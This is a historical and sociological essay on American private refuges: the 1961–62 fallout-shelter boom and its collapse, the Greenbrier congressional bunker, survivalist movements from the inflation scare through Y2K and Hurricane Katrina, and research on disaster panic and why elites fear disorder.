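A small trade in private shelters already existed when Kennedy took office. A New York businessman had founded a shelter company in 1954, and from 1958 the federal government encouraged families to build their own shelters, partly because it did not want to pay for public ones. According to American Heritage, long-standing advocates of home shelters included Nelson Rockefeller, governor of New York and grandson of the founder of Standard Oil, and the magazine publisher Henry Luce. Another advocate, the Nobel prize-winning chemist Willard Libby, built a cheap shelter at his home in Los Angeles, but a brush fire destroyed it in November 1961.

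Demand for fallout shelters jumped in the summer of 1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was threatening to force the Western powers out of Berlin by the end of the year. On 25 July Kennedy addressed the nation on television, asked Congress for $207 million for civil defence and told families they should know what to do in an attack. In September *Life*, one of Henry Luce's magazines, devoted an issue to shelters and opened it with a letter from Kennedy. The owner of a Chicago shelter company told *Time* that Khrushchev and Kennedy had done the most to increase his sales.

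According to *The Struggle to Sell Survival* (2019), a history of the shelter trade, the number of officially approved regional distributors rose from 51 to 351 between July and December during the boom, and thousands of other firms opened without approval. A Las Vegas swimming-pool company turned one of its pool designs upside down and offered it as a shelter. Prices ranged from $150 to tens of thousands of dollars. One widely advertised steel kit for a basement cost $725, about an eighth of a typical family's annual income, while a Sacramento firm charged $5,000 to $6,000 for a prefabricated shelter for six. Federal housing officials let families borrow up to $10,000.

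Interest in shelters often did not lead to sales. James Cline, who managed a lumber company in Michigan, put a $725 shelter on display, and more than two thousand people walked through it in eight weeks, but he sold only one. Some of his neighbours accused him of warmongering. In Detroit, James Byrne spent $20,000 on advertising and offered salesmen $100 per sale, but they sold none. The manufacturer said two men could assemble its kit in two to four hours, but Byrne's workmen took ten, and then found that filling the walls with sand would take another ten.

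Firms that built the shelters themselves did better for a while. One in Orlando averaged two sales a day at $2,195 each after Kennedy's speech. But customers could hardly tell an honest builder from a fraud. A family on Long Island borrowed to pay $1,250 for a shelter in their cellar, and the company left it unfinished and disconnected its telephone.

By May 1962 the Chicago dealer who had praised Khrushchev and Kennedy was telling *Time* that the shelter market was dead. About 600 shelter companies had gone bankrupt by early 1963, and some of the remaining companies relabelled their shelters as protection against tornadoes.

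### How many were built, and by whom

*Consumer Reports* estimated that Americans bought 200,000 shelter kits in 1961 and 1962. There were about 55 million households, so fewer than one in 250 bought a kit, though the estimate leaves out shelters built without one.

Surveys give a much higher number. *Some Public Views on Civil Defense Programs* (Nehnevajsa, Brodie and colleagues, 1964) reported interviews with a national sample of 1,434 people in mid-1963. Of these, 31 people, or 2.2 per cent, said that they and their families had set up a fallout shelter. Applied to every household in the country, that rate would mean about 1.2 million shelters, or about 800,000 at the lower end of the margin of error. A Columbia University survey that year found 2 per cent, and a Michigan State University survey in 1961 found 1.4 per cent. Gizmodo's *How Americans of the 1960s Really Felt About Nuclear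 Fallout Shelters* gives 1.4 per cent as a national figure for 1962, but the Michigan State survey covered eight large cities, where fewer people had room to build.

The most likely reason for the gap is that people called very different things a shelter. About eight of the 31 shelter owners in the national sample rented their homes, and tenants are unlikely to have built bunkers on their landlords' property. A few careless answers would also inflate such a small percentage. Nobody counted purpose-built shelters, but the number was probably closer to the sales estimate than to a million.

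Levine and Modell (1964) studied shelter owners in *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue*. Their team conducted 1,828 interviews in nine communities in the north-eastern United States early in 1963. They used building permits to find people who had planned a shelter, and interviewed neighbours for comparison. The owners of 76 homes said they had a shelter. At least a quarter of these shelters cost $1,000 or more, but another quarter cost less than $100, and some owners had only chosen a part of the house to shelter in. Half met the official structural standard, thirteen had ventilators and eight had radiation detectors.

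Shelter owners were typically richer, better educated and better informed about nuclear matters than the people around them, and more active in local affairs. They were also more willing to accept armed force as a tool of national policy. Across the whole survey, however, better-informed and higher-status people were less likely to favour fallout shelters, while poorer people worried more about an attack and supported shelters more. Of those who understood the technology best, a small group built shelters and a larger group doubted that shelters would help.

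Neither survey has much data on the very rich. In the national sample, three of the 76 people with family incomes of $15,000 or more had a shelter, as did one of the 178 managers, officials and proprietors. None of the 32 people who called themselves upper class had one. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but they show no sign of a rush to build shelters. If people would give up half their wealth to survive, a $725 shelter that always worked would be worth buying for a family with $10,000 if the probability of attack was above 14.5 per cent, and for someone with $1 million if it was above 0.145 per cent. By this insurance calculation, millionaires should have bought shelters far more readily than anyone else, unless they doubted that the shelters would work.

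Some wealthy people prepared. Marjorie Merriweather Post, heiress to a cereal fortune, had bomb shelters at Mar-a-Lago, her mansion in Florida, and Standard Oil of New Jersey kept an emergency headquarters with bedrooms in a former mine in upstate New York. But these are individual cases, and the mine was a refuge for the company's management.

### The quarrel at the shelter door

Some shelter owners feared their neighbours as well as the bomb. Leo Hoegh, the head of civil defence under President Eisenhower, testified in 1960 that many hid their shelters so that neighbours would not know where to go. In August 1961 *Time* quoted a man in suburban Chicago who planned to mount a machine gun at the hatch. The following month L. C. McHugh, a Jesuit priest, argued in the magazine *America* that a family could rightly use force against people trying to break into its shelter. Other clergymen were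 appalled, and the columnist Walter Lippmann condemned the idea of "each family for himself". Some communities feared outsiders too, and a civil defence official in Riverside County, California, suggested that residents arm themselves against refugees from Los Angeles.

Levine and Modell found little of this hostility among people who owned shelters. Only a small minority approved of using force to keep out the uninvited, and most expected to admit as many neighbours as they could. The typical shelter had room for eight, more than most families needed. Three-quarters of the owners said their neighbours knew about the shelter, and nearly all the neighbours were indifferent to it. The owners were interviewed when no attack was under way, so their answers do not predict how they would have behaved during one. The answers do suggest that few owners had built mainly to keep other people out. A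 buried concrete shelter is also a poor defence against a crowd, which could block the air intake.

### A refuge for Congress

The federal government built a shelter for Congress under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in the mountains of West Virginia, about 250 miles from Washington. *Fallout Shelters* dates the work to 1956–62. The hotel was adding a new wing, which hid the construction. The shelter had blast doors weighing many tons, dormitories for about 1,100 people, a decontamination area, a clinic, and halls where the House and Senate could meet. Government employees posing as television repairmen kept it ready for thirty years.

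The bunker's designers relied on distance and secrecy. Its walls and doors could keep out fallout and withstand an explosion some miles away, but not a direct hit, so it lost most of its value once the Soviet Union knew where it was. It also needed hours of warning, but missiles could reach Washington in about thirty minutes, and the Soviet Union was already deploying them when the builders finished.

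The journalist Ted Gup revealed the bunker in the *Washington Post* in 1992, and the government gave it up soon afterwards. Thomas O'Neill, a former Speaker of the House, told Gup that he had lost interest in it when he learned that his wife could not come. Most members of Congress did not know the bunker existed, so it is evidence of state planning rather than of their own fear. The missile silos of these years are also evidence of state planning. Reid Hoffman told Osnos that brokers later offered such silos to billionaires.

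### More warheads, fewer shelters

If the weapons themselves drove shelter building, demand should have kept rising through the 1960s. The Defense Department released the official American warhead figures below in 2010. The Soviet figures are estimates that Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the same year.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Private shelters in the United States |
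|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | A small trade |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 2,471 | Approved distributors rise from 51 to 351 in six months |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | Dealers call the market dead by May |
| 1963 | 28,133 | 4,238 | About 600 firms bankrupt by the start of the year |
| 1964 | 29,463 | 5,221 | No reported revival |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 | No reported revival |
| 1966 | 31,175 | 7,089 | No reported revival |
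| 1967 | 31,255 | 8,339 | No reported revival |

Americans had most reason to fear the Soviet nuclear arsenal, which more than doubled between 1962 and 1967. The number of missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory grew even faster, from a few dozen in 1962 to more than a thousand by 1970.

The shelter column is much weaker. No annual count of private shelters exists, so it relies on a mix of dealers' remarks and business failures. Bankruptcies exaggerate the fall in demand, because too many firms had entered at once and many had been open for only a few months. Shelters also last for years, so once the people most eager for one have bought it, sales will drop even if everybody stays as frightened as before. But saturation cannot be the whole explanation, because Levine and Modell found that 8 per cent of the people in their nine communities were still thinking seriously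 of building a shelter in early 1963, several times the proportion who had one. The boom did end, but its exact size and speed are uncertain.

The easing of the Berlin crisis explains much of the timing of the shelter trade's decline. Khrushchev dropped his deadline in October 1961, and the trade was failing by the following spring. Levine and Modell found that, among people who had seriously considered building a shelter and then changed their minds, about as many mentioned the easing of world tension as mentioned the expense. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 fits this explanation less well, because it brought the United States and the Soviet Union closer to war than Berlin had. Byrne put his display shelter on a lorry, cut the price by $100 and drove it round parking lots and shopping centres, but he couldn't sell it and eventually gave it away. He was only one dealer, and the public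 phase of the crisis lasted less than a week, which left little time to build anything. But interviewers who questioned the same people in March and October 1962 also found little change in their general mood.

Cost can explain why so few people ever built shelters, and most of those who still hoped to build one said it was why they had delayed. It does not explain the decline, because shelters did not become more expensive in 1962 and some became cheaper.

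It is harder to judge how far hopelessness deterred people from building shelters. Rose lists doubts about surviving blast and heat among the main reasons Americans did not build, along with money, easing tension and moral unease. *Life* told its readers in September 1961 that 97 out of 100 people could survive with shelters, but by January 1962 it said only that shelters would somewhat improve their chances. Levine and Modell found that 71 per cent of townspeople thought the chance of surviving an attack was at least even if people in their neighbourhood had shelters, against 35 per cent without them. Most people had not given up on shelters, though better-informed people were more doubtful.

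The treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere came too late to cause the collapse. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in August 1963, when most of the shelter firms had already gone out of business. It may have helped prevent a revival by ending the regular news of fallout from tests.

Government policy probably mattered more. In November 1961 the historian Arthur Schlesinger, then an aide to President Kennedy, advised him to stop endorsing private shelters because the question had "turned ugly". The administration shifted to public shelters, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, tightened its rules on what shelter salesmen could claim. Buyers no longer had the president's encouragement, and they had lost trust in the sellers. Switzerland, by contrast, passed a law in 1963 requiring shelters in new homes, and by 2006 it had more shelter places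 than inhabitants. Swiss householders faced the same weapons as American ones, but their government consistently told them to build shelters.

Nuclear weapons are the best example so far of a technology that people feared for what it would do to them directly, the kind of danger that the sociologist Ulrich Beck later made central to his theory of modern risk. The design of the shelters confirms this, since thick earth and two weeks of food would help against fallout but would do little against strikes or taxes. But people built shelters when a political crisis made war seem near and the president told them to prepare, and most stopped while the danger from the weapons was still growing, so the size of the arsenals does not predict when they built.

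## Survivalism from the inflation scare to Hurricane Katrina

### Fear of paper money

By the late 1960s few Americans were buying fallout shelters, and the new advocates of private refuges worried mostly about the dollar. Foreign governments could still exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, but the United States no longer held enough gold to pay them all. Consumer prices, which had risen by less than 2 per cent a year in the early 1960s, rose by more than 5 per cent in 1969. In 1967 Harry Browne, an investment adviser, began giving seminars on how to survive a collapse of the currency. Don Stephens, an architect, advised him on how to build and stock a remote house, and everyone who attended the seminars got a copy of Stephens's reading list, the *Retreater's Bibliography*.

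Stephens used "retreater" to mean someone who prepared a place away from the cities before trouble came and planned to avoid fighting by staying out of sight. Retreaters expected the government to print dollars until nobody would accept them. Farmers and lorry drivers would then stop supplying the cities, and hungry people would start looting. Gold and silver might preserve a family's savings, but the family would also need its own food and water in a place where looters were unlikely to come.

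The first part of the forecast came true. President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold in August 1971, and the government devalued the dollar twice in the next two years. Inflation reached 11 per cent in 1974, after Arab states cut off oil exports to the United States, and 13.5 per cent in 1980. But the shops stayed open, and no hungry crowds left the cities. Gold briefly reached $850 an ounce in January 1980, so many people who had taken the retreaters' investment advice made a lot of money. Those profits may have made the rest of the forecast more convincing, though they were not evidence that looters would come.

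### Tappan, Saxon and Ruff

Mel Tappan, who had worked in finance, discovered the movement through Stephens's column in an investors' newsletter, the *Inflation Survival Letter*. He moved to Rogue River in southern Oregon, partly because it was not downwind of any likely nuclear target, and started his own newsletter in 1977. He told readers to arm themselves and to settle in thinly populated areas, because he expected violence to be worst in the cities. He also wrote the book *Survival Guns* and a column for *Guns & Ammo*. The people who followed him to Oregon tended to be well off. The sociologist Richard Mitchell, in *Dancing at Armageddon* (2002), quotes Tappan's complaint that they included "too many doctors and lawyers" and too few plumbers, electricians and carpenters.

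Kurt Saxon, whom Osnos describes as a far-right publisher, wrote for people who wanted to make things themselves. His newsletter *The Survivor*, which first appeared in January 1976, reprinted old instructions for pioneer crafts. Saxon advised readers to lie low in the countryside and defend themselves against "killer caravans" of looters from the cities. He claimed to have invented the word "survivalist" because he thought gun owners disliked the stigma of being called retreaters. Saxon worried about prices, but when he explained why people wanted to leave the cities, he mentioned dangerous streets and the bussing of white children to black neighbourhoods, so some of the movement's appeal was racial.

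Among the forecasters of ruin, Howard Ruff had by far the largest audience. He wrote for ordinary savers, and his *How to Prosper During the Coming Bad Years* was a bestseller in 1979. Other forecasters told people to buy gold, silver and Swiss francs, while Ruff, according to Reason's *Interview with Howard Ruff*, offered a complete survival programme that began with a year's supply of food. Ruff was a Mormon, and his church had long told its members to store food, so this advice was older than the inflation. He also recommended Krugerrands, South African gold coins. In a public television interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, the presenter introduced him as a response to a "national wave of anxiety" about soaring prices.

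A family could follow much of Ruff's advice without expecting society to break down. Prices rose by about 13 per cent during 1979, while federal rules limited the interest on an ordinary savings account to about 5.5 per cent. Buying tinned food early was therefore a reasonable investment, provided the family ate it. A full larder in 1979 is poor evidence that its owner feared a catastrophe.

The sellers did well. The magazine *Rain* (1981) reported that Ruff had made about $20 million from his books, newsletter and dried food, and that a California mail-order firm called Survival, Inc. was taking in $1 million a year. *Rain* accused the trade of playing on people's fears and did not explain how it arrived at the figures. In 1981 Ruff followed his bestseller with *Survive and Win in the Inflationary Eighties*. Tobias (1997) pointed out in *Dusting Off the Books* that inflation then fell further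 than in perhaps any other decade.

By then many survivalists worried less about money than about nuclear war. Bruce Clayton's *Life After Doomsday* appeared in 1980, as the United States and the Soviet Union were renewing their arms race. It covered fallout, but also how to fortify a house. A diagram from a 1964 army manual showed where to hide loopholes under the porch and the eaves, so that the occupants would not have to shoot through the windows. Even readers who feared the bomb were therefore preparing to defend themselves against other people afterwards.

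### What Mitchell found among survivalists

Mitchell, who taught at Oregon State University, spent about seventeen years among survivalists. He told his publisher, the University of Chicago Press, in an interview that he had mainly taken part in their activities and corresponded with them at length. He went to private meetings, public conferences and paramilitary training camps in eight American states and two Canadian provinces. He had expected survivalists to be like the violent men in the news, but most of the people he met were not.

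Survivalists included loggers, manual labourers, lawyers, physicians and film executives. Oregon State University also lists dentists and millionaire business leaders. Leaders of survivalist groups included a computer engineer who had buried 42 school buses to shelter 500 of his neighbours in a war, a retired officer who called for the killing of all Jews, and an unemployed construction worker who had sold his expensive guns to pay for the care of the family dog.

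Mitchell concluded that survivalists mostly talk. They spend years reading, revising their plans, inspecting their equipment and writing to one another, and few ever do anything violent. He thought them optimistic because the disaster in their stories was always one they could manage. They had plenty to buy in daily life but little to do that mattered, and the stories let them imagine being useful.

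He also found that people tended to expect disasters that matched what they already had. Those who hoarded valuables expected financial trouble, those with guns talked about marauders, and those with shelters worried about fallout. A doctor in Los Angeles, who feared for the monetary system and the big cities, thought that his thirty years of growing orchids would help him after a disaster. If people choose their scenarios this way, some may have a refuge before they come to fear the disaster it suits.

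Mitchell's method is better for studying talk than for studying wealthy owners. He met people who went to meetings or answered letters, but a rich man can quietly buy a ranch without doing either. His work also has fewer dates and sums of money than conversations. He did, however, look at the property market, where wealthy buyers left more evidence.

Bob McQuain, an estate agent in Grants Pass, near Tappan's home, specialised in retreats. He told Mitchell that in the 1980s he could not find enough ranches of five to eight hundred acres for clients with a million dollars or more to spend. By the end of the 1990s wealthy buyers were building houses of 4,000 to 6,000 square feet on smaller plots, with concealed shelters, sometimes inside walled developments that McQuain called "survivalists suburbs". A firm in Portland built homes with hidden strongrooms and backup systems for heat, light and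 clean air, at four times the usual construction cost. Its architect advised customers against gun ports, because attackers who recognised a fortress could always bring a bigger gun. In the late 1990s another estate agent was offering disused missile complexes for under $2 million each.

Many buyers never moved in. At Ponderosa Village, a retreat development in Washington State that opened in 1977, 170 of the 202 plots had sold by the end of the century, but owners lived on only 47 of them. Some of the absent owners may have wanted a holiday home or a profit as much as a refuge. A New England lawyer with a six-figure income was open about having mixed motives. She planned to buy a large farm with six or seven other families and build holiday houses that would serve as a tax shelter until they were needed as a fallout shelter.

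Mitchell did not regard the feared collapse as pure fantasy. In Albania in 1997, many people lost their savings in fraudulent investment schemes that the government had seemed to approve of. Protesters raided arms depots, the army fell apart and thousands fled abroad. This is close to what Stephens's retreaters had predicted for the United States. But the rebellion started in the rural south and spread to the cities, so a farmhouse might not have been as safe as Tappan imagined.

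### Reagan and distrust of government

The movement grew in the 1980s, and Mitchell thought President Reagan had contributed. He told Osnos that, for the first time in his life, the highest authorities in the country were saying that solving problems collectively through institutions did not work, and people asked themselves what to do instead. Reagan had said in his January 1981 inaugural address that government was the problem. He meant to argue for lower taxes and less regulation, but a survivalist could take his words as official confirmation that nobody would come to help.

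The timing supports only part of this explanation. Stephens, Tappan, Saxon and Ruff had all found their readers before Reagan took office, and as the movement grew during his first term, the public became more trusting of government. In the American National Election Studies, the proportion of people who trusted the federal government to do what is right most or all of the time fell from about three-quarters in 1964 to about a quarter in 1980, then recovered to 44 per cent by 1984. Reagan may have given survivalists a respectable way to express their distrust, but he did not create it.

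According to the University of Chicago Press's summary of Mitchell's book, survivalists object most to an abundance of empty choices and less to repressive government. If that is right, survivalism should stay fairly steady for as long as consumer society lasts, which makes the booms hard to explain.

### The year 2000

The largest scare of the 1990s came from a computer problem called Y2K, short for "year 2000". Many older programs stored each year as two digits because memory was expensive when programmers wrote them. In 1999 such a program could calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34, but in 2000 it would get 00 − 65 = −65 and might reject the record, produce nonsense or stop. Some programmers had also failed to treat 2000 as a leap year. Nobody had a complete list of the programs and control chips that contained such errors, and a wrong date from one company's computers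 could disrupt another's.

To repair a program, engineers had to find every date in it, then either store years as four digits or add a rule for interpreting two-digit years, such as reading 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. They then tested the program with the clock set forward. The US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent more than $8 billion. The research firm Gartner had estimated a worldwide cost of $300 billion to $600 billion.

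Some people who understood the Y2K fault prepared privately. Edward Yourdon, a well-known software expert, moved from New York to New Mexico, and in 1998 *Wired* described other programmers who were setting up retreats. Gary North, who had published an economic newsletter since the 1970s, warned that organisations would not finish their repairs in time and that power and banking would fail. Most people did much less. Officials advised keeping a few days' supplies, as for a winter storm. The Federal Reserve had an extra $50 billion in banknotes ready in case people emptied their accounts. No known survey shows how many wealthy people bought refuges, but many who ran large companies paid for repairs, which reduced the danger for everyone.

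The Y2K computer fault was real, though very little went wrong on 1 January 2000 and many people decided it had been a hoax. In Sheffield, in northern England, a hospital computer that had not been properly repaired miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and wrongly placed them at low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Nor does a quiet New Year say much about what would have happened without repairs. Suppose someone gave even odds that the unrepaired fault would have caused a widespread breakdown, and thought that the repairs had a 95 per cent chance of preventing it. She would then expect a quiet outcome with a probability of 95 per cent if the danger was real and 100 per cent if it was not. After the quiet outcome, her estimate that the danger was real should be:

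(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49

It has fallen by about one percentage point. Countries that did less are better evidence of whether the spending was necessary. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States, and they also had little trouble. This suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary, though these countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that international suppliers had already corrected. North's forecast was less accurate than the engineers' warnings, because he predicted that the repairs would fail, and they did not.

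Earlier periods had no case of a technical danger in prosperous times, and Y2K comes close to one. At the end of 1999, unemployment was about 4 per cent, inflation was below 3 per cent and share prices were near a record. People still prepared, and they stopped soon after the date had passed, which supports the technology account. But distrust of government had not disappeared, and armed militias had formed after the deadly federal siege of a religious sect at Waco, Texas, in 1993. The supplies people gathered, such as food, cash and a generator in the country, would also have suited Ruff's readers twenty years earlier, and they did not protect computers from the date error.

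### September 11 and the New York dinner

Seventeen years before the attacks of 11 September 2001, a survivalist told Mitchell a story in which subversives attack an American landmark or command centre, the economy falters, and troops leave for wars abroad. Invaders or rebels then arrive, and the government confiscates guns and supplies. Mitchell heard the same story in his home town on 12 September 2001. He thought the attacks had made other people more willing to listen to the story but had not changed it.

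Very wealthy people had begun having similar conversations. Robert Dugger, a former financial industry lobbyist who was then a partner in the hedge fund Tudor Investment Corporation, told Osnos about a dinner in New York after the attacks and the collapse of technology shares. A group of multimillionaires and a few billionaires discussed how the United States might end and what they would do. Most said they would fly their families in their own planes to ranches in the West or houses abroad.

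One sceptical guest asked whether the others would also take the pilot's family and the maintenance men, and how many of their servants they would bring if revolutionaries were breaking down doors. By the end of the evening, most of the guests agreed that they could not simply leave. The planes were useless without the people who flew and maintained them, and those people had families to protect.

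This account of the dinner is the earliest detailed one here of very rich Americans planning together to escape, but it is one man's memory of a conversation some fifteen years earlier, and by the end the guests had talked themselves out of the plan. At least some of them presumably already owned the ranches and houses they mentioned, so the conversation is not evidence that fear had led them to buy anything. They feared the end of the country and, judging by the sceptic's question, revolution. Neither trigger was a frightening new invention, since the hijackers had used knives and ordinary airliners, and the fall in shares was a financial loss.

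Some of these conversations took place without a recent attack. One December during the 1990s stock-market boom, Mitchell overheard two film executives in a Santa Monica coffeehouse. After working out their profits from a new film, they agreed that a crash was coming and that insiders would get their money out first. They then discussed buying land on an island in Mexico where they could fish and grow vegetables. Mitchell's account of survivalism as storytelling suggests that they may only have been enjoying themselves.

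### Hurricane Katrina and Neil Strauss

When Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast in August 2005, the levees protecting New Orleans failed and most of the city flooded. More than a thousand people died, and thousands waited for days in the heat for food and transport, while officials reacted to rumours of violence that were often false. Forecasters had warned of the storm days in advance. Several survivalists told Osnos that Katrina had affected them most. He told Fresh Air they reasoned that if the government could not protect a city from a hurricane it knew was coming, it could not protect them from anything else.

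Wealthy people elsewhere drew too broad a lesson from Katrina. The disaster showed that several levels of government had failed at flood defence and evacuation, which is weak evidence about their ability to keep banks open or prevent a revolution. Residents with money had also mostly driven away, and those who were worst off tended to be poor people without cars.

Neil Strauss, a former *New York Times* journalist, became interested in survivalism a year after Hurricane Katrina. A technology entrepreneur who was learning to fly and making escape plans introduced him to a group of wealthy preppers, including billionaires. Strauss described his conversion in his book *Emergency*. He became a citizen of St Kitts, a Caribbean island state, moved assets into foreign currencies and trained to survive with only a knife and the clothes he was wearing.

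These preparations would have been little use in a flood. St Kitts is in the path of Atlantic hurricanes, and a second passport is most useful to someone who wants to leave the country for good or fears what its government may do. Katrina may have prompted Strauss to prepare, but he was preparing for a wider failure of the American state. He was also a writer looking for material, and he is the only source of information about his wealthy acquaintances.

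### Barton Biggs and the lessons of the Second World War

Barton Biggs, a former chief global strategist at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, gave the wealthy a historical argument for owning a retreat. In *Wealth, War and Wisdom* (2008), he studied how investors' fortunes fared in the Second World War. Shares held their value much better in the countries that won than in those that lost or were occupied. Occupiers could take whatever they could find and carry away, including art and the contents of bank vaults. A working farm was harder to remove and also fed the family.

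Biggs advised his readers to "assume the possibility of a breakdown of the civilized infrastructure" and to own a self-sufficient place with seed, fertiliser, medicine, tinned food and wine. He thought riots could temporarily overcome law and order even in America and Europe. His book came out months before the worst of the 2008 financial crisis, so the panic that followed cannot have prompted it.

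Farms preserved wealth better in some wars than in others. A French family with a discreet farm might keep it through the German occupation. But Jewish owners lost both farms and businesses wherever the Nazis ruled, and after the war the new governments of Poland and Hungary broke up large estates, as the Bolsheviks had done in Russia. A farm protects a fortune against hunger and looting only if the next government recognises the owner's title. That risk is a reason to hold property in more than one country, which Biggs's wealthiest readers could afford.

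### The three tests applied

| Case | Trigger | Feared event | What the refuge could withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreaters, 1967 to about 1980 | Inflation, devaluation, the oil embargo | Worthless money, then looting | Shortages and, with distance, crowds |
| Survivalists of the early 1980s | A renewed arms race | Nuclear war and its survivors | Fallout and armed intruders |
| Y2K, 1998 to 1999 | A computer fault with a known date | Failure of power, banks and supplies | A period without shops or electricity |
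| New York financiers after 2001 | Terrorist attacks and a market crash | The end of the country, revolution | Local disorder, if the staff stayed loyal |
| Strauss after 2005 | The failed response to Katrina | A state unable to protect its citizens | Loss of a home country |

Inflation and government failure triggered more of these scares than any invention did, which fits the disorder account. Y2K is a clear exception. The arms race is a partial one, because nuclear weapons were no longer new by 1980 and had become frightening again as American-Soviet relations worsened. The borrowed-scenario account explains the choice of refuge better than it explains what triggered the scares. A remote house with food, water and guns was the recommended protection against inflation in 1976, nuclear war in 1981 and faulty computers in 1999.

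Inequality does not explain when the movement began. Saez and Zucman estimate that the share of American wealth held by the richest 0.1 per cent was near its twentieth-century low in the late 1970s, when Ruff and Tappan were finding their readers. The doctors and lawyers who moved to Oregon had good incomes and savings that inflation could destroy, but most were far below the top 0.1 per cent. Billionaires appear in the record only after 2001, when the largest fortunes had grown much larger, and only through the recollections of Dugger and Strauss.

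## Sociological explanations of why the powerful fear disorder

Property owners in Paris in 1871, British air-raid planners in 1937 and American survivalists in 1976 prepared for different events, but all expected ordinary people to become dangerous once order weakened. Since the 1950s, sociologists have compared that expectation with what people do in disasters and mostly found it wrong. Some have also asked why powerful people still believe it.

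### What people do in disasters

Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* traces the modern form of this belief to Gustave Le Bon, a French writer alarmed by the Paris Commune and violent strikes. In *The Crowd* (1895), Le Bon argued that people in a crowd lose their independent judgement and that emotions spread among them like an infection. Military strategists took up his ideas after the First World War. One of them, J. F. C. Fuller, predicted that 500 aeroplanes could throw London into a panic within half an hour. In the 1950s the head of American civil defence claimed that panic might be a more destructive weapon than the atomic bomb. New weapons prompted these fears, but both men described a crowd out of control.

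The American government set up the Strategic Bombing Survey in 1944 to study the effects of air attack, and its researchers later questioned thousands of German and Japanese civilians. According to Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, they found little chaos apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. However, Germans who had been bombed were more likely than other Germans to feel hopeless and to distrust their leaders. Bombing demoralised people, as strategists had expected, but did not cause the riots they had thought would follow.

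In the early 1950s, Charles Fritz, who had worked on the Survey, and his team at the University of Chicago interviewed people who had just survived tornadoes, explosions and other disasters. He concluded that survivors became friendlier and more helpful than usual, and that a disaster could briefly create "a kind of social utopia". Enrico Quarantelli, who started on the same team, later co-founded the Disaster Research Center, which sent researchers to disaster sites while memories were fresh. He told Clarke that he could recall only a very few marginal cases of panic in nearly 700 field studies. Quarantelli was relying on memory, and Clarke concedes that nobody has statistics on how often panic occurs.

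In some disasters people were too calm. In May 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in one room with three exits. When staff told them to leave, most queued quietly at the two side doors. People began to scream and push only when smoke and fire came in. Clarke thinks more would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology investigated the evacuation of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. For *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*, Averill, Mileti and colleagues (2005) interviewed 803 randomly chosen survivors by telephone and more than 200 others in person. They estimated that about 17,400 people were in the two towers when the first aircraft struck, and that 99 per cent of those below the damaged floors got out alive. Survivors described crowded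 stairs, delays and help from strangers, but no general panic. So few people died on the lower floors that there cannot have been a deadly stampede there, which interviews with survivors alone might have missed because its victims could not be interviewed.

These findings depend partly on a strict definition. Clarke takes panic to mean excessive fear that leads to reckless attempts to reach safety, so he does not count people who ran from the falling towers as panicking, because running was sensible. He also puts little weight on the supper-club guests who climbed over tables. More behavior would count as panic under a looser definition, but the narrow one fits the claim by Le Bon's followers that frightened people turn on each other. Mawson (2005) reviewed the research in *Understanding mass panic and other collective responses to threat and disaster* and found that people in danger usually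 look for family, friends and familiar places, sometimes for so long that they leave too late.

### When disorder did follow

Most of this research is American, and Clarke (2003), in *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events*, claimed only that panic was rare "at least in the United States". People can also loot or kill without panicking. After an earthquake destroyed much of Tokyo and Yokohama in 1923, rumours spread that Koreans were poisoning wells and starting fires. Vigilantes, police and soldiers killed several thousand Koreans. Japan's Home Ministry had helped spread the rumours, so the massacre does not support the idea that crowds turn violent when authority weakens.

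The New York blackout of July 1977 better supports the fear of crowds. After lightning cut the power, people looted or damaged more than 1,600 shops in one night, and police arrested over 3,000. The city had stayed calm during the blackout of November 1965. The 1977 blackout came during a heatwave, after high unemployment and a fiscal crisis in which thousands of police officers had lost their jobs. Since the same technical failure had such different results, the city's condition beforehand probably mattered more than the failure itself.

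An epidemic may give people more reason than an earthquake to turn against each other, because strangers can spread infection. Palladium reports that the historian Samuel Cohn searched the records of hundreds of epidemics over 2,000 years and found violence or persecution before the nineteenth century only during the Black Death, and then only in Germany and the Low Countries. But in the nineteenth century, disorder accompanied outbreaks of plague, cholera and smallpox.

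Disaster researchers have also mostly studied events that lasted days or weeks, with help arriving from outside. Survivalists worry about a year without food deliveries, which is closer to the siege of Leningrad. Hundreds of thousands of people starved there in the winter of 1941 to 1942, and the police arrested about 2,000 for cannibalism, but the city did not revolt. However, the Soviet state remained firmly in control, while survivalists assume that no state will be in control during the catastrophe they fear.

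### Elites and panic

Lee Clarke and Caron Chess noticed that people almost always attribute panic to the general public. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), they proposed three relationships between panic and elites, chiefly meaning people who run governments and other large organisations. Elites may fear that the public will panic, they may cause panic, and they may panic themselves.

Clarke had already described how the fear of panic does harm. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the electricity company did not tell people how serious the situation was, because it wanted to keep them calm. Before the year 2000, the official in charge of the American government's computer repairs came to worry less about failing machines than about an overreacting public. People trust an organisation less when they find out that it has falsely reassured them. The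 US Army said its programme to destroy chemical weapons could not release gas, but the programme then released mustard gas and sarin. People living nearby may therefore ignore the Army's warning if a dangerous leak happens.

Officials can cause panic by frightening people unnecessarily or by trapping them. In Ghana in 2001, police fired tear gas into a football crowd of about 30,000 when the exits were locked, and around 130 people died. Officials themselves panic when excessive fear leads them to act recklessly. Expecting disorder may make this more likely, since a mayor who expects a crowd to run wild is more likely to believe a rumour that it has.

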